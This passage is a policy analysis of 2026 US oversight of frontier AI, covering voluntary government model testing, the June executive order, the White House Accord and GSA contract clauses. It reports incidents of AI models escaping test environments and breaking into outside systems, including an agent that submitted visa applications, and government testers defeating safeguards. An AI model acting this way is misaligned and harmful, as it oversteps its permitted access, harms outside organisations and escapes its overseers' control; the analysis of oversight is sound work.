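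Officials from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which means the developer can act on the testers' findings or ignore them.

The public learns much less. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, but that figure measures only the institute's activity. In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). The web page announcing the May agreements also disappeared from the government's site. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details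 deleted from US government website*, which draws on Reuters, found no official explanation.

Neither institute can delay a release because of a bad test result. The developer can fix the problem, wait, or release the model anyway. Another part of the government might then act under a general power, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it issued an export-control order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

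### What the tests have found

UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, is one of the best-known of 2026. The testers used a simulated 32-step cyber attack called "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in 3 of 10 runs, according to a second-hand summary on corsummit.netlify.app. Its success rate on expert-level offensive tasks was 73%, according to the same summary.

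Completing a long chain of steps is much harder than completing any single step, because one failure can end the attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need to succeed about 96% of the time per step to finish 30% of its runs. With a 90% success rate per step, it would finish only about 3%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again, but it shows why finishing even three runs was notable.

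Ten runs are too few to give a precise success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one, whose owner might notice the intruder and respond. The test is good evidence that the model can sometimes carry out a long attack without help, but much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against a well-defended company.

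It is hard to point to anything Anthropic changed because of this result. The test measured a capability, so it did not reveal a particular flaw to fix, and Anthropic had still not released Mythos to the public in late May, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Governments reacted more visibly to the model. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that when Anthropic first previewed it in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives.

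Tests of safeguards have led to clearer changes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. UK AISI had also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI made repairs in response to some of them. Anthropic reported the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a general way to defeat them. Both companies chose what to disclose, so these examples probably show the arrangement at its best. Still, they suggest that developers will act on a finding when the repair is easy and the flaw could embarrass them.

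### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Because of Mythos, some officials in Washington decided that separate agreements with CAISI were not enough. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that the White House was studying an order that would let developers release new models only after the models had been proved safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the American market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective, so Hassett was implying that the government could block a model's release.

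Officials had already considered requiring early access to new models. Some wanted developers to submit models for review as a condition of winning government contracts, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. That condition would have made testing nearly compulsory for any developer that wanted federal business, without a new law.

By the time an order was ready for President Trump to sign, the review was voluntary. The draft, leaked in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have let developers give the government access for "up to 90 days", and a separate clause denied any power to create a licensing requirement. This contradicts The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, which reported that the draft contained a mandatory 90-day review. Reports about the earlier proposals may have caused the confusion.

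The White House invited the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the reversal to a phone call from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who relayed industry fears that the review would slow American companies and help China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead.

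Companies disagreed about the order. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were among its opponents, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, saw the affair as a sign that frontier developers were shaping national AI policy more than the federal government was.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. The text published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets a maximum testing period of 30 days, down from 90 in the leaked draft.

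The order created a category called the "covered frontier model", for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests. The order also told officials to design a framework under which a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
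- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that would get the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as the period before public release. The partners would normally get the model before the public, so the government could have it for more than 30 days before public release. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could offer the government just one day.

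The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department, which acts through CAISI's parent body. The new process is also narrower than CAISI's testing. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the testing provisions authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot cite those provisions to block a release. The clause leaves officials' powers under other laws intact, so it did not prevent the export-control order later that month. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. A company worried that an agency might keep its model too long or share it too widely would have to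 rely on a separate agreement or another law for protection.

### The framework that companies saw in August

Officials had until 1 August to design the framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, and on 3 August a White House official said the work was finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not describe the contents, and CBS News could not get details either (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

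White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also lists Google and reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards.

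The threshold for a covered model is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A reasonable argument for this secrecy is that a developer that knew which tests counted could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which capabilities worry the NSA most. But a company without access to the threshold has to ask officials whether its model is covered.

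The White House decided not to publish the framework itself, although the order does not classify it. The argument for secrecy is weaker here. The order called for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and what officials may do with a model. Publishing a rule on who may copy a model, for example, would reveal very little to an attacker but would help outsiders judge whether the government can protect what it receives. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could themselves become a target.

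Other governments also do not know whether they would count as trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any would. The European Union declined to comment and the UK did not reply, so it is unclear whether UK AISI would get models through the American process or only through its own agreements.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are a harder case. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it after a bad test. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so its last good chance to act on test results is before release. Giving trusted partners a head start may help them repair their systems, but it does not limit what others can do with the model later. Axios' sources said that the meeting on 4 August covered open models, but did not say what the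 participants decided. The order contains no separate rule for open models. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open models had largely been left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

The White House had still not made its testing framework public by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There was also no public list of the companies that had joined or the models that had gone through the process. The known examples of early access that summer came before the framework was complete. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, Forlini reports. Since these developers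 were already cooperating, the two cases cannot show whether the framework made a difference.

### Whether consent is enough

Supporters of voluntary testing stress that it informs officials quickly. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, and the framework was ready by the start of August, when none of the bills in Congress to require testing before release had become law. Cooperation may also produce better information than a legal demand, since a willing developer can provide a version without safeguards and explain how it works. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that early review can delay a release, but they argue that the security benefits justify the delay. They fear that the alternative is a series of private deals with no stable rules, followed by panicked regulation after a serious attack.

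Critics reply that a tester who needs the company's permission cannot really fail its model. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, contrasts AI with industries where companies cannot approve their own products, noting that a drug company cannot approve its own medicine and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. He calls CAISI a "bit player" and describes Britain's institute, UK AISI, as far larger and more powerful. But UK AISI cannot refuse a release either, so extra staff can improve its findings but cannot make them binding. The White House Accord of September 2026 does not solve this problem, because the companies hire the auditors themselves, with a deadline of 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

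Dependence on developers' consent may also affect how an institute tests, because one that asks for too much time or publishes a harsh report risks losing access to the next model. Most results are secret, so it is difficult to know how often this happens. The Congressional Research Service identifies more concrete ways the order could fall short: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the danger.

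Secrecy weakens a voluntary system's main sanction, damage to reputation, because a company can ignore a private warning without having to explain itself to customers and journalists. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology, Forlini reports. The AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* includes the views of a critic who questioned what the review would do about harmful capabilities that companies build or test internally before release.

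Some developers worry that voluntary review will gradually become compulsory. Before the cancelled signing, Sacks told Trump that the process could act as a licensing system in practice and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). He later praised the June order for expressly forbidding new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

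That protection is real but not very durable, because a president can replace an executive order at any time. Trump rescinded Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. A full licensing system would probably need a statute, but officials could revive the idea of making review a condition of federal contracts. There was political support for going further. Before the cancelled signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to make testing mandatory, and a YouGov poll cited by The Daily Signal found that 82% of American voters favoured requiring early government access.

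Companies may also treat the review as compulsory without any change in the law. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules. After the export-control order, a developer could reasonably suspect that refusing a test would make officials more willing to use their other powers. The critics' complaint that companies can refuse is therefore somewhat overstated, at least for a company that officials are watching closely. But this pressure depends on who is in office and gives the developer no clear standard to meet.

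The framework will probably burden some companies more than others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped shape it and can plan for it, while a smaller developer may not know whether its next model is covered. Officials also help choose the trusted partners, and Frazier and Rozenshtein describe this as a way for government to pick winners and losers. A bank or software company that isn't chosen would have less time to prepare for attacks that the new model makes possible.

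## The White House Accord of September 2026

The June order concerned government access to new models, so it did little about how developers control the models they already run. That control became a pressing issue over the summer, when AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems. The administration responded with another voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is named after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

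Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had made the White House commitments of 2023. The new accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

### The four layers

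The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits": internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of its board.

The internal controls must monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. Each signatory's controls must also "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this clause with recent incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other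 organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models got out of their environments.

Read literally, the hacking clause is demanding, because a single intrusion would show that the controls had failed. The rest is much looser. Each company decides how closely to monitor a model and which results should worry it. It promises to fix "any issues", but the accord does not define an issue. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord also does not require a company to hold back a model that it cannot fix.

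The internal team has to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Many developers already have safety teams, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out, so this promise may change little. The accord does not prevent the people who built the controls from also checking them, and it does not give the team power to delay a release. Without that power, a team depends on managers to act on its warnings. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

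The external check is potentially the most valuable promise and also the least defined. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Since the company decides what it intends, an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. For example, if a developer scans one in every thousand agent sessions for signs of hacking, the auditor could confirm that the scan runs properly without assessing whether it covers enough sessions.

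The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two jobs. An auditor usually compares a company's procedures with a standard, while an evaluator tests the model itself. A company could hire either and keep its promise. The accord sets no testing method and does not provide for a common or government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. It also does not specify how often audits take place or what the auditor may see. An auditor who can read only written policies will learn far less than one who can examine logs and question staff.

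The accord also does not define "independent". The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. The text does not rule out an auditor that also sells consulting to the company or whose staff recently worked there.

The board committee oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. This lets safety staff and auditors raise concerns without going through executives, which might have helped at OpenAI. But the accord names no other recipient for the reports, and a company does not have to publish the audit or send it to the government.

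The committee's independence is uncertain too. American stock-exchange rules require listed companies to have an audit committee whose members may not take consulting fees from the company. The accord has no equivalent restriction. Even a strict one would offer limited protection at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and so can replace directors who disagree with him.

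The signatories could fill some of these gaps themselves, because they also agreed to meet regularly and set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A shared method for testing whether a model can escape its environment would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to delay releases, so the companies may find the least restrictive standards the safest to adopt.

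### The task force and the December dates

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. In his post, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump presented the Force as a sequel to the accord. But according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, nothing the government had released by then gave the Force a role in enforcing the companies' promises.

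The White House did not publish the Force's charter, but the Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained a copy. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* relays their accounts. The Force must report to Trump and his chief of staff within 120 days on standards for advanced models, the consequences of overregulation, and AI risks, including threats to civil liberties and cybersecurity. It may also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

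The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days run from that date, the report is due on 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission the president's science advisers to write a separate report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, they did not discuss new laws or rules.

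Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Clayton told CNBC that the first meeting set out "a protocol and path" for implementing it, as quoted in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Michael's job is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan reported that the Force's leaders had already warned AI companies that they would not accept late incident reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid responsibility. The first case before them involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

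With this warning, the Force used the occasion of the accord to publicly demand something the companies had not promised. Under the accord, news of an incident goes to the board committee, and no clause requires anyone to notify the government. A company might well comply anyway, because one of the officials making the demand chairs the FTC and another helps run the Pentagon's technology programmes.

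The promises themselves had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. CNA lists the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

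The order of these steps is odd because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit against. Its board committee could also hold the first compliance review before the standards are finished, since both have the same deadline. No date was announced for the first audit, so a company could meet every deadline without an auditor having examined anything. The dates would still let outsiders ask a definite question, such as whether a company has an auditor by the end of December. The December meeting is the last reported step in carrying out the accord.

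### When a false claim becomes illegal

The government cannot enforce the accord, but it may be able to act against a company that lies about keeping it. Section 5 of the FTC Act, a 1914 consumer-protection law, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

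The FTC would have a good case against a developer that advertised independent audits of its AI agents but had never hired an auditor. The claim would be a false statement of fact, and it would probably matter to a business choosing an agent to run on its network. The case would be harder if the auditor existed but also earned large consulting fees from the developer, because the FTC would have to show that customers understood "independent" to exclude this. A claim to have "robust" controls may be too vague to be false.

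The law does not require a company to keep the promise. A developer that publicly withdrew from the accord and stopped claiming to follow it would normally not be deceiving anyone from then on. A broken promise is also harder to treat as deception than a false statement about the present, unless the company never intended to keep the promise or kept advertising it after abandoning it. Wording such as "will aim to" makes a deception case even harder. Companies therefore have an incentive to say little about their audits, which would protect them legally but leave the public less informed.

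The FTC has used Section 5 in this way before. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement between the US and the EU, American companies could certify that they followed certain privacy principles. In January 2014 the FTC settled with 12 companies, including three professional football teams, that had falsely claimed that their lapsed certifications were current. Joining was voluntary, but companies that told customers they were members had to be telling the truth.

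The FTC usually responds to a first violation with an order rather than a fine. The order may last 20 years, and a company that breaks it can face heavy civil penalties. Facebook agreed to an order over its privacy claims in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. For an AI company, the main risk from a false claim about audits might be years of FTC supervision, with a large fine only if it broke the order.

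Customers cannot sue under Section 5, so enforcement depends on the FTC's willingness to bring a case. Its chairman, Ferguson, now also helps lead the task force implementing the accord. He may learn early that a company is not complying, but a case against a signatory would embarrass an administration that has presented the accord as a success.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The FTC was already investigating the industry when the companies signed. On 30 September a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs over the dangers their technology might pose to consumers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the FTC is looking at alleged unfair or deceptive acts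 and may issue formal demands for information.

Unfairness is a separate charge from deception and does not require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC could in principle bring this charge against a developer whose agent damaged customers' systems, even if the developer had advertised the agent honestly.

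There is no sign that the inquiry concerns the accord. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates the inquiry's start to the summer. According to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, Ferguson began it before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI made that disclosure in July, so the inquiry predates the accord by at least about two months. The FTC could later ask whether companies have told the truth about their audits, but no official has said that it will.

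NDTV Profit also reports that the FTC expects to seek testimony from executives and to examine METR, a research group that tests frontier models. Groups like METR are natural candidates for the evaluator's role under the accord. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violations or what enforcement might follow.

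### Audits with a law behind them

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires AI developers to undergo safety audits. A signatory of the accord can dismiss its auditor and lose only some goodwill, but a developer covered by SB 315 would break the law by doing so. A statute also applies to every company that fits its definitions, so a developer cannot avoid an audit by declining to sign an agreement.

Requiring an audit by law does not by itself make it rigorous, and the rules for auditing public companies show how much else a law may have to settle. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors. The auditor's opinion on the accounts also goes to investors, not only to directors. The accord contains none of these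 protections. California has taken a step in this direction with new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

The European Union combines a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models with binding duties. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

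Meta must still comply with the AI Act despite rejecting the code. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Following the code is one way to show compliance, and a company that rejects it has to convince the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

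The code is also more specific than the accord about outside checks. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests, and to send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and find nobody qualified. These exceptions could excuse many companies from outside testing while there are few evaluators. Still, the company must justify its decision to a regulator that can fine it, whereas under the accord it answers to its own board.

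### The dispute over self-policing

Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and has ruled out federal AI regulation. He fears it would slow the industry in its race with China. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang gave a commercial reason to expect them to do so, saying "Safety is how trust is earned." A company whose agents attack other people's computers will struggle to sell them to banks and hospitals.

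The administration also argues that new rules could harm competition. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create a "moat" around them. Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new entrants. Ferguson and Trump say officials will instead strictly enforce existing laws against bad conduct, and the Force is considering how liability law applies to AI companies. Enforcing existing law is a serious alternative to an AI statute, but it works mostly after someone has been harmed, and it depends on courts applying old doctrines to an agent that did something its developer never asked for.

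Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue. He has pointed to how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, worked out risk models with the financial industry. He may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such an organisation, which can fine or expel its members, but the law generally requires brokers to join and a federal regulator supervises it. The banks that negotiated with the Federal Reserve also knew it could inspect and punish them. Without a law requiring membership, an AI body would depend on companies' willingness to stay in it.

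Critics doubt that the promises are strict or clear enough, and Baker Botts notes that the controls do not appear to apply to the wider industry. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan said the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and fellow Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or just publicity, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start".

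The critics' case is stronger on enforcement than on the accord's content. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, also includes outside audits and board oversight, and the accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that start now will learn which audits are practical, and lawmakers could use those lessons. But the companies would also be setting the starting point for later rules, and because they can keep their audit reports private, Congress may have to rely on the companies' own accounts of how well the audits worked.

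## Purchasing rules for civilian agencies

A government that buys an AI system can put its own standards in the contract and cancel the order if the vendor breaks them, whereas the companies that signed the White House Accord will write most of the Accord's standards themselves. California and a group of American cities and states began moving toward this use of contracts in 2023, mostly by asking vendors questions before buying. The federal government has since gone further with standard terms for its civilian agencies.

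### From a presidential order to a contract

An executive order binds federal agencies, not the companies that sell to them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies on the president's behalf, normally turns the president's instruction into a memorandum, and agencies then adjust their purchasing procedures. A vendor has no duty to comply until a contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, puts the terms in its contract.

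OMB issued two general memoranda on AI in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as who gets a benefit. An agency has to test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and give the people affected a way to appeal. These rules don't bind vendors directly, but an agency can't assess a product without information from its maker, so officials have a reason to demand that information in the contract.

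M-25-22, the memorandum on buying AI, requires contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Contracts must also protect the agency from becoming dependent on one supplier, for example by letting it take its data elsewhere. Agencies should buy American AI as far as they can, although the memorandum does not ban foreign products.

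In July 2025 President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" added a condition on the output of large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. Agencies may buy only LLMs developed in line with two "unbiased AI principles". The first is truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

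OMB memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, explains how vendors show compliance, mainly with documents. The basic set is an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar description, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask about training, tests for bias, the standing instructions a developer gives its model, and changes another company has made to the model. OMB advised agencies not to demand model weights.

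Neither the order nor the memorandum sets a test that a model can pass. This makes compliance easier for large developers, which already publish most of these documents. It also means two agencies could read the same model card and disagree about whether the model is neutral. The vendor bears some of that risk. Under the order, contracts must make the vendor pay to remove the model if the agency terminates over a breach that the vendor has had a reasonable chance to fix.

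### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for much of the government, so other agencies can rely on a clause in its contracts instead of drafting their own. Its Schedule of pre-negotiated contracts has included products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI since August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. On 6 March 2026, GSA proposed adding clause 552.239-7001 to Schedule contracts.

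GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required vendors to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) linked the draft to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes".

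GSA's draft also said that an AI system could not refuse a government request because of the vendor's or developer's "discretionary policies", but that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. Vendors probably could not always meet the first requirement without doing either. Some refusals come from a separate filter that a developer can switch off, but others come from what the model learned in training, and retraining is often the only dependable way to remove them.

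The draft took priority over any conflicting terms from the vendor, or from a developer that had no contract with the government. This reversed the usual position for commercial software, where an agency starts from the vendor's customary licence. For instance, the draft's licence for any lawful purpose would have overridden a usage policy that banned surveillance. The parties could agree to revise the licence for a particular order, so an agency could still accept a use restriction, but no developer could insist on one.

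Vendors also had to use only American AI, with no components that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled. Much software contains open-source code from many countries, so a literal reading might have excluded even the leading American products. Within 30 days of winning a contract, a vendor had to disclose every AI system it used for the work, and whether anyone had modified the system to satisfy rules other than those of the US federal government.

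GSA retreated on several of these points in a redraft of 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the redraft narrowed the licence and replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from US companies. The licence no longer promises every lawful use, so a vendor's ban on a particular use would no longer automatically conflict with it. PSC (2026), a trade association of federal contractors, welcomed the narrower licence.

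But the redraft created new work for vendors. It added four companion clauses, one each for companies that develop, operate, integrate or provide an LLM, and vendors had to pass the right one to each supplier. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) pointed out that some of those companies might not be party to the government's contract.

*The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (Tillipman, 2026) argued that the redraft also left an important boundary undefined. GSA wanted to stop vendors from exploiting what they learned about the government's work while still letting them keep ordinary technical records, such as processing times. The redraft therefore exempted a technical record from the data rules only if it contained no government information or "government usage context". GSA defined neither term.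 A jump in activity at one agency, for example, might be a routine load figure, or it might reveal an unannounced investigation. Tillipman proposed asking whether the record exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether harmless records would reveal this when combined.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, with a definition that resembles Tillipman's test. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describe the main changes.

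| | March draft | June redraft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | Purchases where an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into or comes out of it |
| Conflict with vendor's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |
| Foreign AI | Ban | Preference for models from US companies | Preference for systems developed and run in the US |
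| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow the unbiased AI principles | Detailed duties to follow them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suppliers | Vendor answers for their compliance | Four clauses, one for each role | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension of the AI system | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

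The right to suspend at any time probably adds little to the government's power, since the government can normally already end a contract for its own convenience. The rule on conflicting terms matters more. It stayed in all three versions despite the industry's objections, so a vendor selling through GSA can't use its commercial agreement to avoid the duties on data, reporting and deletion.

The clause has applied to new GSA solicitations (invitations to bid) since 19 October 2026, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule through an update called Refresh 34, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (17 November 2026). The clause is still a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's codified rules that lasts until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. FedScoop found no dates for the rulemaking.

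### What a small vendor can promise

A ten-person firm might sell a civilian agency a tool that summarises letters from the public. The firm has no model of its own, so its software sends each letter to a large developer's model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The firm uses the API under the standard terms that any customer accepts online.

The September clause would cover this sale because the LLM does the tool's main job and the letters go directly into it. The June exception for common commercial products might have helped the firm, but GSA has since clarified that document and productivity tools can fall under the clause. If the firm sold a filing system in which summaries were a minor extra, the LLM might count as "incidental", and the clause would not apply.

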